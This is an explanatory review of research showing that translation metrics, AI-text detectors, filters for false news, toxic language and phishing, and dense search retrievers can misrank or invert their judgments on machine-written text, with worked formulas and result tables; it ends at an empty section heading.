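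A better test of that uses only machine translations. In *Hard to Translate, Harder to Detect*, Zamaraeva, Martínez and Gómez-Rodríguez (2026) had GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 translate the subtitles of five Soviet comedies into English, focusing on 71 lines that Russian speakers still quote. In one line from a children's show, an actor playing the wolf introduces himself with a rhyming boast about piglets. Without help, Opus translated it accurately but lost the rhyme. When given an explanation of why the line matters, it rhymed "gruff" with "stuff".

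The models worked under six conditions, from no help at all to a full set of approved translations. One of the researchers scored the results without knowing which condition had produced them. The team then compared the human ranking of the conditions with rankings by CometKiwi, MetricX and a third learned metric, xCOMET, all run without references:

| Metric, quoted lines only | GPT-6 Sol | Claude Opus 5.5 |
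|---|---|---|
| CometKiwi | −0.67 | −0.55 |
| MetricX | −0.61 | −0.25 |
| xCOMET | −0.31 | −0.09 |

These are rank correlations averaged over the films. The metrics tended to rank unaided translations among the best and those made with explanations among the worst, the opposite of the human ranking. Zamaraeva and colleagues attribute this to the metrics favoring closeness to the original, which the explanations were meant to overcome. On the full subtitles, where a few famous lines have little effect among thousands of ordinary ones, the metrics' average correlations ranged from −0.31 to +0.13.

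For individual renderings pooled across all the films, the correlations were weak but positive, between 0.04 and 0.20. The inversion therefore appears when the metrics are used to rank ways of producing a translation, as a developer choosing between prompts would do. The size of the inversion is uncertain because there were only one evaluator and six conditions per film. CometKiwi's result is the firmest, since its averages for both models were so low that chance would rarely produce them.

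## AI-text detectors that rank human writing as more machine-like

An AI-text detector should score machine-written text higher than human writing. Several well-known detectors almost always do so on standard test sets, but on some other texts they score the human writing higher in nearly every comparison. The clearest cases involve detectors that need no training and rely on machine text being more predictable than human text, which isn't always true.

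### Detectors that need no training

These detectors use the same word probabilities that perplexity is calculated from. *Fast-DetectGPT* (Bao, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) attributes the greater predictability of machine text to how models learn. A language model picks up the collective habits of a vast number of writers, whereas individual people choose words for what they want to say.

Suppose that after "The cat sat on the", a model gives "mat" a probability of 0.5, "floor" 0.3 and "roof" 0.2. Four common detectors would then compute these values for the next word:

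| Detector | What it computes | If the word is "mat" | If the word is "roof" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood | Logarithm of the word's probability | −0.69 | −1.61 |
| Log-rank | Logarithm of the word's place in the model's ranking | 0 | 1.10 |
| Entropy | How uncertain the model is before the word appears | 1.03 | 1.03 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | Log-likelihood plus entropy, divided by the expected spread | 0.92 | −1.59 |

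Each detector combines its word-by-word values over the whole text. Entropy depends only on how widely the model spreads probability over the possible next words, so it is the same whichever word the writer chose. Fast-DetectGPT adds entropy to the log-likelihood, so an improbable word suggests a human writer only where a more predictable word was available. On passages from five open models, Bao and colleagues measured an average AUROC of 0.99 for Fast-DetectGPT, 0.87 for log-likelihood and 0.50 for entropy.

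An AUROC below 0.5 sometimes means only that the score's sign is reversed. *Detecting the Machine* (2026) reports below-chance results on question-and-answer text for a simple score that treated high perplexity as evidence of machine writing. The machine answers were more predictable than the human ones, so reversing the score is the right fix for such texts. The inversions in the next test are harder to fix, because the same detectors had the right sign on ordinary text.

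### Imitations of Austen and Dickens

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Personalization Tricks Detectors*, built the StyloBench benchmark to test detectors on text that imitates a particular writer. The literary part uses books by Jane Austen, Charles Dickens, Fyodor Dostoyevsky, Plato, Bernard Shaw, Jonathan Swift and Mark Twain. For each author, the researchers further trained three fairly small models (Qwen3-4B, Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-4) on up to 3,000 passages. Each model then wrote continuations of 1,000 other passages by the same author, given only the first 30 tokens (words or parts of words) of each. The detectors had to tell these continuations from the real passages.

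The blog part uses 1,000 posts from a collection made in 2004. Four larger models imitated the bloggers, with one to three other posts by the same blogger in the prompt and no extra training. For comparison, the researchers used M4, a general test set with text from Wikipedia, Reddit, WikiHow, arXiv and peer reviews. All the detectors used the open model GPT-J to compute probabilities.

The table shows the AUROC for some of the models:

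| Detector | General, Cohere | Blogs, Qwen2.5-72B | Blogs, GPT-4o | Literary, Llama 3.1 8B | Literary, Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.09 |
| Log-likelihood | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.09 |
| Log-rank | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.10 |
| Lastde | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.07 | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| Entropy | 0.32 | 0.13 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.76 |

Fast-DetectGPT's score fell from 98.78% on Cohere's general text to 8.71% on Qwen3-4B's literary imitations, where it rated the real author's writing as more machine-like in about 91% of pairs. Entropy's score rose, though not because it is a better detector. The benchmark treats high entropy as a sign of machine writing, which was mostly wrong on the general set but right for the imitations, since they had higher entropy than the originals.

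Excluding entropy, the AUROC was below 0.5 in 90 of 126 combinations of detector, model and author in the literary part, compared with 10 of 120 combinations on the general set. The blog results were milder, with average AUROCs across all seven detectors of 0.84 for Qwen2.5-72B, 0.69 for each of two Claude models and 0.40 for GPT-4o. But the lowest AUROC in the table, 0.07, was on GPT-4o's blog posts. It came from Lastde, a detector that combines likelihood with how much the word probabilities vary through a text.

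Imitation may not be the only cause of the literary result. The three literary imitators were base models, which have not had the post-training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. In a later test without any imitation, *Attacking Only Half the Data* (Shill and Nandi, 2026) found that the detector Binoculars had an AUROC of 1.00 on text from ChatGPT but only 0.43 on text from MPT, an older base model, when MPT picked its words partly at random. The real passages may also have been unusually easy for GPT-J to predict, since its training data included public-domain books. This explanation is a guess, but it would fit the results for Austen, whose much-reprinted novels produced the strongest inversions.

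### Finding the most inverted feature

Gao and colleagues attribute the inversion to a feature that marks machine text in one domain and human text in the other. They looked for it in GPT-2's activations, the lists of numbers the model computes internally as it processes a text. They first trained a simple classifier to separate human-written news from Austen's prose. It rated machine-written news as more news-like than the human articles, and imitations of Austen as more Austen-like than her own writing.

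To find the feature that changes most, take the activations of one machine and one human text from the general domain, g₊ and g₋, and one of each from the imitation domain, s₊ and s₋. Subtracting human from machine gives two difference vectors:

v_G = g₊ − g₋  and  v_S = s₊ − s₋

A feature corresponds to a direction w, a vector of length 1. The projection wᵀv measures how far a difference vector v extends in that direction. Multiplying the two projections gives

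q(w) = (wᵀv_G)(wᵀv_S)

The product is positive if machine text has more of the feature than human text in both domains, or less in both, and negative if it has more in one and less in the other. The most inverted feature is therefore the direction with the lowest total q over many sets of four texts.

The product can also be written as wᵀ(v_G v_Sᵀ)w. Swapping v_G and v_S leaves its value unchanged, so the matrix in the middle can be replaced by the average of the two versions, which is symmetric:

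Aᵢ = ½(v_G v_Sᵀ + v_S v_Gᵀ)

Adding up these matrices over all the sets gives a matrix A, and the total to minimise is wᵀAw. A symmetric matrix has a set of perpendicular directions, its eigenvectors, which it only stretches, shrinks or reverses, each by a factor called its eigenvalue. For any w of length 1, wᵀAw is a weighted average of the eigenvalues, so its minimum is the smallest eigenvalue, reached when w is the corresponding eigenvector.

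As an invented example with two features, suppose machine news is 2 units less varied in vocabulary than human news, while machine imitations are 2 units more varied than the originals. Machine text is also 1 unit neater in its punctuation in both domains. Then v_G = (−2, 1), v_S = (2, 1), and

A = [ −4 0 ; 0 1 ]

The eigenvalues are −4 for vocabulary and 1 for punctuation, so vocabulary is the inverted feature.

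This calculation finds an inverted direction in almost any data. For a single set of four texts, the smallest eigenvalue is negative unless the two difference vectors point exactly the same way. The direction matters to the extent that it predicts the detectors' errors on other texts. Across 45 subsets of the general and imitation data, the gap between machine and human text along this direction had an absolute rank correlation with AUROC above 0.77 for six detectors. For entropy, the correlation was about 0.6 in size, with the opposite sign.

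Those correlations could reflect the difference between two kinds of data, so the researchers ran a more controlled test. They shuffled the words of texts into nonsense, then split the shuffled texts into high and low groups along the inverted direction. Six detectors still separated the groups, with AUROCs above 0.6, and entropy separated them in reverse. When the researchers split the texts along a perpendicular direction instead, the AUROCs stayed between 0.4 and 0.6. This is good evidence that the detectors respond to the feature. The feature doesn't explain every inversion, however, because the direction did not account for differences within the general set.

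The feature seems to be related to variety. Gao and colleagues estimated how many dimensions a text's word representations fill. More dimensions suggest more varied wording. Human writing scored 10.0 in the general texts and machine writing scored 6.6, but in the Austen texts, the real passages scored 12.0 and Phi-4's imitations scored 13.1. If a detector treats repetitive wording as a sign of machine writing, an imitation with more varied wording than Austen's will look human to it.

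### Predicting the change from shuffled text

StyloCheck, a test from the same study, estimates how much a detector depends on the inverted feature before anyone runs the detector on a full set of imitations. It takes two human-written passages, one general and one literary, and makes 800 versions of each by shuffling the words to different degrees. The 50 versions with the highest values on the inverted feature stand in for machine text, and the 50 with the lowest stand in for human text. A detector with an AUROC well above 0.5 on these versions relies on the feature and should get worse on imitations, while one with an AUROC below 0.5 should improve.

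StyloCheck correctly predicted the direction of change for all seven detectors. To check the size of the change, the researchers ran StyloCheck 100 times, averaging five sets of shuffled texts each time, and correlated the results with each detector's actual drop from the general set to the literary one. The correlation exceeded 0.5 in 90% of runs and 0.7 in 78%. The paper's introduction claims correlations consistently above 0.85, which these results don't support.

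Even the lower correlations may overstate how well StyloCheck works, because each covers only seven detectors and one of them, entropy, moves in the opposite direction from the rest. A single point that far from the others can produce a high correlation even if the method can't rank the other six. StyloCheck also needs the inverted direction first, which takes some examples of machine imitations to find. It is more useful for warning that a detector depends on variety than for predicting the detector's accuracy.

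### Why reversing the score doesn't work

Reversing Fast-DetectGPT's scores would raise its AUROC on Qwen3-4B's literary imitations from 0.09 to 0.91, but lower it on Cohere's general text from 0.99 to 0.01. A user would need to know which kind of text they had before deciding whether to reverse the scores.

Knowing that a text may be an imitation isn't enough to decide whether to reverse a detector's scores, because the right choice also depends on the author and the model. For imitations by Llama 3.1 8B, Lastde scored 0.15 on Austen and 0.87 on Dostoyevsky. On blogs, log-likelihood scored 0.95 when the imitator was Qwen2.5-72B and 0.42 when it was GPT-4o. The user would have to know which model might have written the text, and would then have little need for a detector. Reversing the scores in the GPT-4o case would also raise 0.42 only to 0.58, not much better than guessing.

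Even without any imitation, a detector's ranking can reverse between types of text or between models. An AUROC below 0.5 means that the detector tends to rank human writing as more machine-like. On the general set, log-likelihood had an AUROC of 0.99 for peer reviews written by text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, but 0.22 for the same model's arXiv text. In *DetectZoo* (2026), a comparison of many detectors, log-likelihood's AUROC ranged from 0.30 for Qwen2-7B to 0.58 for a DeepSeek model within one set of tests.

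Limiting the influence of extreme words is a more promising repair because it doesn't require knowing the sign. A few odd words can make a detector based on average rank fail. If a 500-word text contains one word that the model ranks 20,000th, that word adds 40 to the average. In *Robust Detection of LLM-Generated Text under Contamination* (2026), the rank detector's AUROC fell from 0.95 on clean text to 0.07 on text with some words replaced at random. Capping the extreme values raised it only to 0.55, but raised Binoculars from 0.79 to 0.95. On clean text, the cap barely lowered Binoculars' AUROC but reduced the rank detector's to 0.88.

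### What happens when human text changes too

Researchers often test a detector's robustness by altering machine text and comparing it with unaltered human writing. But people also run their own work through grammar checkers, paraphrasers and formatting tools. Shill and Nandi therefore altered both human and machine text in the same ways and tested nine openly available detectors on two collections of text. They calculated one AUROC with clean human text and another with altered human text.

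In the usual test, which alters only the machine text, the alterations appeared to improve the AUROC in 39 of 162 combinations of detector and alteration. None of these gains remained significant when the human text was altered too, because the detectors had been responding to the alteration.

One alteration that readers can't see seemed to raise the AUROC of the log-likelihood detector from 0.75 to nearly 1.00 when only the machine text was altered. When the human text was altered too, the AUROC was only 0.58. At a threshold that flagged 1% of unaltered human texts, the detector flagged 98% of altered human texts, and in the second collection it flagged all 1,440. The alteration moved human text towards "machine" by 2.3 times the normal gap between the two groups, and machine text by 1.4 times. Since machine text started one gap ahead, the two groups ended up almost level.

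Fast-DetectGPT flagged 2% of the altered human texts as AI-written with a weaker language model and 99.9% with a stronger one, although the stronger model did better on unaltered text. Cleaning up the text before scoring it removed the problem, and log-likelihood's false-positive rate fell back to 1%, but cleanup can't undo changes to the wording itself.

A detector's AUROC can also rise while the detector becomes less useful in practice. Paraphrasing the machine texts raised the AUROC for five of the nine detectors, but all nine caught fewer machine texts at the 1% threshold. Binoculars' AUROC rose from 0.85 to 0.93, while the share of machine texts it caught fell from 74% to 68%. AUROC counts every pair of human and machine texts equally, but a user who wants few false accusations cares mainly about the machine texts that score above nearly all human writing.

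### Trained commercial detectors

The most direct reply to these findings is that institutions can buy detectors that don't depend on predictability alone and are trained on large collections of human and machine writing. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), Jabarian and Imas (2025) tested three of them: Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai. The test used 1,992 human passages from before 2020, including news, reviews, novels and résumés. Four models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4, each wrote a matching passage for every human one.

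The commercial detectors had AUROCs between 0.96 and 1.00 for every genre and model, and Pangram's never fell below 0.997. None showed inversion, even on excerpts from old novels. At a threshold of 0.5, Pangram flagged no human passages, Originality.ai flagged 0.1% and GPTZero flagged 0.7%. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) found no errors by Pangram or GPTZero on 200 human texts, but a sample that small can't rule out a 1% error rate.

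Trained detectors need examples similar to the text they will check. Jabarian and Imas also tested an open detector built on the language model RoBERTa and trained on output from GPT-2, a 2019 model. Its AUROC was below 0.5 on news from all four models and on résumés from three of them. In the StyloBench study, a RoBERTa detector trained on the general set scored almost 1.00 on that set but 0.53 on the literary imitations. Training it on the imitations instead raised its literary score to almost 1.00, but it scored only 0.68 on blogs.

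The research group Epoch AI has since tested detectors on imitations of particular authors, which the NBER test did not include. It showed Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro five passages by a real author and asked for a new piece in the same style. The June 2026 versions of Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai missed 10%, 11% and 18% of these imitations, compared with 1% or less of the texts from a plain prompt. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of 495 human passages, and Originality.ai flagged 4%. These misses don't show that the detectors ranked human writing as more machine-like than the imitations. A detector that flags 90% of the imitations and none of the human texts has an AUROC of at least about 0.9, assuming its verdicts follow its scores.

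Commercial detectors may be recognising the style of AI assistants more than machine authorship itself. Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, had base models and their post-trained versions continue the same human-written openings. They matched the continuations for length and removed garbled base-model output. Pangram flagged 98.5% of the post-trained models' text and 9.2% of the base models', while GPTZero flagged 84.5% and 2.9%.

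Training a model further on one author's work can remove its assistant style. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared ordinary prompting with a version of ChatGPT trained further on a single author's complete works. Pangram's detection rate fell from 97% with prompting to 3% with the further training, and GPTZero's fell from 91% to zero, but neither flagged any human text. This is the closest counterpart to StyloBench's literary test among studies of commercial detectors.

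## Filters for false news, toxic language and phishing

Unlike an AI-text detector, a filter for harmful text should ignore whether a person or an AI wrote the text, because a scam does the same damage either way. Developers usually train such filters on texts that people have sorted into harmful and harmless, and until recently people had also written nearly all of those texts. Training rewards any feature that separates the two groups, including side cues such as clumsy wording in scams, slurs in abuse and a sensational style in false news.

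Suppose that 60% of the scams in a filter's training set contain a spelling mistake, compared with 10% of the honest emails. A mistake then multiplies the odds of a scam by 6. Correct spelling multiplies them by 40/90, or about 0.44, so the filter treats it as evidence that an email is honest. This makes the filter more likely to let through a scam written by a language model than an equally harmful one written by a careless person.

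A phishing filter that treats spelling mistakes as a sign of fraud will miss more scams when AI writes them, but it will still do better than chance if those scams contain other signs it checks for, such as a request for a password. If spelling were its only cue and honest senders also used AI to correct their emails, its score would not help separate scams from honest mail. If only scammers used AI, honest emails would contain more mistakes than scams, and the filter would tend to rate the scams as safer.

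### False news

An early test on news found the opposite of what the spelling example predicts. In *Fake News Detectors are Biased against Texts Generated by Large Language Models*, Su, Zhuo and colleagues (2023) built two collections from existing sets of human-written news. The larger, GossipCop++, has 4,084 false stories by people and 4,084 by ChatGPT, plus true stories by people. PolitiFact++ has 97 false stories of each kind. They trained ten classifiers based on small language models such as BERT and RoBERTa.

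On GossipCop++, the classifiers caught at least 98% of ChatGPT's false stories but only 56% to 78% of those written by people. The researchers then had ChatGPT paraphrase true stories, and the classifiers labelled 42% to 76% of the paraphrases as false, compared with 7% to 20% of true stories written by people.

On PolitiFact++, all ten classifiers flagged true stories paraphrased by AI more often than false stories written by people. One version of ELECTRA flagged 68% of the true AI paraphrases and 51% of the false human stories, but for some classifiers the difference was only a few stories. These errors penalise AI text instead of favouring it.

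Some of these flags would be right if ChatGPT had introduced errors while paraphrasing. The paraphrases scored 0.95 out of 1 in an automatic comparison of their meaning with the originals, and two of the researchers judged a sample to be about as credible as the originals. Neither check would reliably catch a changed name or date.

To correct this, Su and colleagues added AI-paraphrased true stories to the training data. On GossipCop++, the classifiers' accuracy on such stories rose from 24–58% to 89–95%. The share of human-written false stories they caught also rose, by 6 to 13 percentage points.

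The remedy points to the cause. The original training data contained false stories by ChatGPT but no true ones, so a classifier could do well by learning that an AI style means false news. Su, Cardie and Nakov (2023), in *Adapting Fake News Detection to the Era of Large Language Models*, tested this by varying the training mix. The table shows the share of each kind of GossipCop++ story that the larger version of RoBERTa labelled false:

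| Training data | True, by people | True, by ChatGPT | False, by people | False, by ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false stories by people | 16% | 20% | 78% | 85% |
| True stories by people, false stories by both | 19% | 81% | 75% | 99.8% |
| True stories by ChatGPT, false stories by people | 71% | 5% | 92% | 4% |
| True and false stories by both | 33% | 13% | 84% | 99% |

The filter in the first row was trained only on human writing. It was slightly better at catching ChatGPT's false stories than human ones, as were eight of the ten classifiers trained this way. This is fairly good evidence that such filters don't generally rate AI-written falsehoods as safer than human-written ones, at least for the ChatGPT of 2023.

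In the third row, the filter passed 96% of ChatGPT's false stories as true but only 29% of the true stories by people, a reversal between sources in AI's favour. It flagged ChatGPT's true and false stories about equally often, so it could not tell them apart. A filter could end up with a similar training mix without anyone intending it, if newsrooms used AI for ordinary reporting while the labelled false stories were still old ones written by people.

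The remedy may also make detectors flag more true stories by people. In the last row, with true stories by ChatGPT in the training data, RoBERTa flagged 33% of them, up from 19% in the second row. Some of the increase may simply be due to having fewer human examples, since ChatGPT's stories made up half of the true ones in training and may have displaced stories by people. The first study's before-and-after comparison doesn't include true stories by people.

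A later study comes closer to matched pairs. In *Fake News Detection After LLM Laundering*, Das and Dodge (2025) compared 17 classifiers on human-written news items about COVID-19 and on paraphrases of the same items by three language models. Every classifier was most accurate on the originals, but accuracy fell by only 0.8 to 6.8 percentage points on the paraphrases, with no sign that the signal had disappeared or reversed. Accuracy counts true and false items together, so the extra errors may have been true items flagged as false rather than false items missed.

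The paraphrases made no consistent difference on a second collection, of politicians' statements graded on a six-step scale of truth. The classifiers had little accuracy to lose there, because they were right about a quarter of the time, and always guessing the most common grade would have been right about a fifth of the time.

### Toxic language

Classifiers can learn to recognise AI-written toxicity from examples. In *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation*, Furniturewala and Zubiaga (2025) trained BERT and RoBERTa on human comments from Wikipedia and, separately, on statements about minority groups written by the older model GPT-3. They tested each classifier on the kind of text it had trained on. Accuracy was 78% and 80% on the human comments, and 82% and 86% on the AI statements. Researchers often assume that filters trained on human abuse fail on AI-written abuse, and the paper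 states that such filters frequently misjudge it, but its experiments don't test this.

Shen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *HateBench*, did run existing filters on AI text. They collected 7,838 texts about 34 identity groups from six language models and labelled them by hand as hateful or not. They tested eight filters, including Google's Perspective and OpenAI's Moderation, on these texts and on human posts from Reddit, Twitter and YouTube. Their main measure was the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both misses and false alarms:

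| Filter | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderation | 0.91 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| Perspective | 0.88 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| TweetHate | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| HSBERT | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.55 |

The score was higher on AI text than on human text in 46 of 48 combinations of filter and model. The two sets of texts weren't matched for harm, so this doesn't mean the filters would catch AI-written abuse more often than equally harmful human abuse. Social media posts may also depend more on slang and context than AI text does.

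Much of the drop in the filters' scores on GPT-4's text comes from false alarms rather than missed abuse. GPT-4 swore in 53% of its harmless texts, compared with 17% for GPT-3.5, and Perspective's accuracy on harmless texts fell from 0.82 to 0.46. Swearing was a side cue that made the AI text look more dangerous than it was. Names of groups seem to have a similar effect. When the researchers masked one word at a time, the words with the most influence on the scores included "gay" and "whites" as well as insults such as "inferior".

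In *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison and again found that most filters did worst on human text, with F1 scores between 0.47 and 0.66. They seem to have tuned the filters' thresholds on the AI texts, which would lower the scores on human text. They also tried to collect hateful text from newer models, but GPT-5-nano and another recent OpenAI model produced none. The evidence on AI-written hate therefore comes mostly from older or smaller models.

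The clearest evidence that polite wording gets harmful text past filters comes from *SoftHateBench* (2026), which tests the effect of tone, regardless of author. Its 4,745 texts express hostile views of a group in calm, reasoned language. Several kinds of moderation system caught fewer of these than of texts that expressed the same views openly. This weakness probably matters for AI assistants' output because they tend to write in a measured tone, but people can write that way too. The lower catch rate is not evidence of a reversed signal.

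Adding AI-written examples to the training data helped with toxic language, as it did with false news. In *ToxiGen* (2022), further training on machine-written statements improved two toxicity classifiers on three datasets of human-written text and on machine-written text.

### Phishing

Spelling mistakes are a familiar sign of phishing, so one would expect filters to struggle with fluent AI-written emails. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a review of research on AI-written phishing, tested five academic and five industrial filters without retraining them. They summarised performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which can distinguish a weaker signal from a lost or reversed one:

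MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

TP is the number of phishing emails caught, FN the number missed, TN the number of legitimate emails passed, and FP the number wrongly flagged. A perfect filter has an MCC of 1, and one that does no better than chance has an MCC of 0. The MCC is negative if the filter flags a larger share of legitimate emails than of phishing emails. Suppose a filter checks 100 emails of each kind and always flags 10 of the legitimate ones. Its MCC is 0.80 if it catches 90 phishing emails, 0.52 if it catches 60, 0 if it catches 10, and about −0.09 if it catches 5.

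Nine of the ten filters had a lower MCC on AI-written emails than on human ones. These are the results for six of them:

| Filter | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| SecureNet | 0.78 | 0.53 |
| ScamLLM | 0.63 | 0.42 |
| SpamAssassin | 0.45 | 0.31 |
| Phishing Email Agent | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| Rspamd | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| T5-Phishing | 0.08 | −0.04 |

The filters that worked well on human emails had a weaker signal on AI-written emails, but it was not reversed. T5-Phishing is the only filter in the table with a negative score, and it had almost no signal on human emails either. Its score varied from −0.15 on one model's emails to 0.41 on another's, so reversing its verdicts would be no more useful than reversing those of an AI-text detector.

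Some serious failures don't show up in averages across models. Chen and colleagues tested filters on emails from six models, changing only the model that wrote them. SecureNet caught just 7% of the phishing from one model. PhishingV3, the best industrial filter, had an MCC of 0.05 on that model's emails, barely better than chance, but between 0.47 and 0.50 on the other five models' emails. Another filter caught 88% of the same model's phishing, but its MCC was only 0.20, so it must have flagged many legitimate emails too.

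One cue, the use of persuasion techniques, weakened and partly reversed in AI-written emails. Chen and colleagues scored each email for pairs of these techniques, such as an appeal to authority combined with friendliness. In human-written emails, all 21 pairs scored higher in phishing than in legitimate mail, with differences equivalent to an AUROC of 0.55 to 0.65. In AI-written emails, only two pairs still scored higher in phishing, with an AUROC of about 0.52. Seven showed no significant difference, and twelve scored slightly higher in legitimate mail. AI made the phishing more persuasive, but for most pairs it raised the scores of legitimate emails even more. The reversed differences were small, and the ten filters didn't all respond to these cues in the same way, so the reversal doesn't imply that a filter would rate legitimate AI-written emails as more suspicious than AI-written phishing.

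The human and AI emails also came from different collections, and Chen and colleagues warn that their overall comparison doesn't separate the effect of authorship from other differences between the datasets. Toth, Gruschka and Bisztray (2025) compared more closely matched emails in *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid*. They took 3,300 real emails, had a language model write six versions of each, and asked two general-purpose models to sort them all into phishing, spam and legitimate mail. Qwen-2.5-72B was less accurate on the rewrites than on the originals, while Gemini-3.1-Pro was up to two percentage points more accurate. Most of the models' errors were spam labelled as legitimate mail, so overall accuracy is a poor guide to how well they detected phishing.

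When Gemini could see the sender, links and attachment names as well as the text, it labelled the original and all six rewrites as legitimate for only one supposed phishing email. The researchers investigated and found that the email was a genuine inquiry from a researcher at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, and that the public dataset it came from had mislabelled it.

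## Search systems that rank AI-written passages higher

A search system should rank passages by how well they answer a query, whoever wrote them. Many systems now use dense retrieval, in which a language model turns the query and each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that is often 768 long. A passage's relevance score is usually the dot product of its embedding and the query's, found by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results. For example, with embeddings of only two numbers, if the query is (1, 2), a passage at (1, 3) scores 1 × 1 + 2 × 3 = 7 and a passage at (2, 1) scores 4, so the first ranks higher.

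Closeness stands for relevance because of how developers train these systems. They usually start with a general language model such as BERT and tune it on queries paired with passages people have marked as relevant. Training raises the score of the marked passage, called the positive, and lowers the scores of other passages, called negatives.

### Two versions of every passage

In *Neural Retrievers are Biased Towards LLM-Generated Content*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2023) tested whether authorship affects search ranking. They had Llama 2 rewrite 5,183 scientific abstracts (the SciFact dataset) and 109,739 Wikipedia passages (NQ320K), then put each rewrite in the same collection as its original, with the same relevance label. In a blind check of 50 pairs from each collection, the researchers and their colleagues judged the two versions equally relevant in at least 98% of cases and equally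 well written in at least 86%. By this reference standard, the two versions should score almost the same, so a search system that consistently ranks the AI versions higher is overscoring them.

ANCE, a dense retriever, ranked a relevant human abstract first for 15.3% of the SciFact queries and a relevant AI rewrite first for 24.7%. Dai and colleagues divide the difference by the average of the two figures, which gives a 47% preference for AI text. On this measure, all four dense retrievers favoured AI text in both collections, by 7% to 52%. BM25, which counts shared words, favoured the human abstracts by 24%. But when the language model monoT5 reread and reordered BM25's top 100 results, the preference became 67% in favour of AI.

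BM25's preference for human text isn't stable. It disappeared in the top-ranked position when ChatGPT wrote the rewrites. *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025) concludes that such word-matching systems have no inherent preference. They favour whichever source's wording is closer to that of the queries.

Dai and colleagues also found that the retrievers performed about equally well on the human and AI collections when tested on each separately. A developer who ran only those separate tests would have missed the problem, which appears only when the two versions are ranked together. The results don't show retrievers ranking worse AI text above better human text, since the two versions were about equally good.

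### Measuring preference by rank

Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, use a measure called ΔNDSR@5, which compares how much of the top five each source occupies. Higher positions count more, with the same discount as in nDCG, so position i has a weight of 1 / log₂(1 + i). A source's share is the total weight of its positions divided by the total weight of all five, and

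ΔNDSR@5 = human share − AI share

The measure runs from −1, when AI passages fill all five places, to +1, when human passages do. The places, from first to fifth, have weights of 1, 0.63, 0.50, 0.43 and 0.39. If AI passages come first and third, their share of the weight is 1.50 / 2.95, or 51%, so the result is −0.02 even though human passages hold three of the five places. A result of −0.10 means AI passages have 55% of the weight. Because the measure ignores relevance labels, it shows an unjustified preference only if the two sources are equally relevant.

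### The perplexity explanation

Dai and colleagues noticed that the AI rewrites had lower perplexity than the originals when BERT predicted each word from the words around it. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Perplexity-Trap* that AI authorship raises a passage's score by lowering its perplexity. A passage's subject complicates the comparison because it can affect both perplexity and relevance.

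Researchers had Llama 2 rewrite the same passages at several sampling temperatures to vary their perplexity without changing their meaning. A higher temperature makes a model choose improbable words more often. Rewrites made at lower temperatures had lower perplexity, and the retriever ANCE gave them higher scores. The correlation between perplexity and score was stronger than −0.8 in each of three datasets, but it was calculated from averages for each temperature, which hide the variation among individual passages. Temperature may also change other features of the wording that affect a retriever's scores.

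The researchers then estimated the size of the effect in two steps. They first predicted a passage's perplexity from its source alone (1 for AI, 0 for human), and then predicted its relevance score from that predicted perplexity. With only two sources, the resulting coefficient is a simple ratio:

β = (average AI score − average human score) / (average AI perplexity − average human perplexity)

If rewriting lowers the logarithm of perplexity by 0.4 and raises the score by 0.2, then β, the estimated effect of log perplexity on the score, is −0.5. The estimate would be the same if the retriever ignored perplexity and scored the AI versions higher because they were shorter. The method rules this out by assuming that source affects the score only through perplexity, which is the point in dispute.

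The coefficient was negative and statistically significant in 10 of 18 combinations of retriever and dataset. On a collection of COVID-19 papers, it was positive but not significant for ANCE and for a retriever based on RoBERTa. Both retrievers clearly ranked AI versions higher on that collection, which is hard to explain if perplexity is the cause.

Wang and colleagues offer a mathematical reason for the effect. BERT learns to predict missing words before developers tune it to match queries with passages. Under certain conditions, the gradients of the two training losses are related by

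∂L₂/∂d = K ⊙ ∂L₁/∂d

Here L₁ is the word-prediction loss, L₂ is the retrieval loss, d is the passage's embeddings, and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. A gradient measures how a small change in the embeddings would affect the loss. Since every entry of K is positive, a small change that makes the passage more predictable should also raise its relevance score. This result depends on strict conditions, including that the averaged embeddings of a query and a relevant passage point in exactly the same direction and that tuning leaves the model's word-prediction machinery intact.

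Their correction subtracts the estimated effect:

corrected score = score − β × perplexity

Because β is usually negative, this correction adds the most to the scores of passages with high perplexity, which are more often human. With β estimated from 128 training examples, it cut one retriever's preference for AI text from 49% to 10% on a set of general web queries, measured over the top three results. It overcorrected ANCE, turning a 21% preference for AI text into a 35% preference for human text. Retrieval quality usually fell by less than two points out of 100, but for the BERT retriever it fell by almost eight on the COVID-19 papers.

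Adding points for perplexity can correct the ranking even if perplexity isn't why the retriever ranked AI-written passages higher. Human-written passages tend to have higher perplexity, so the added points move them up regardless of the cause.

### Retrievers before and after tuning

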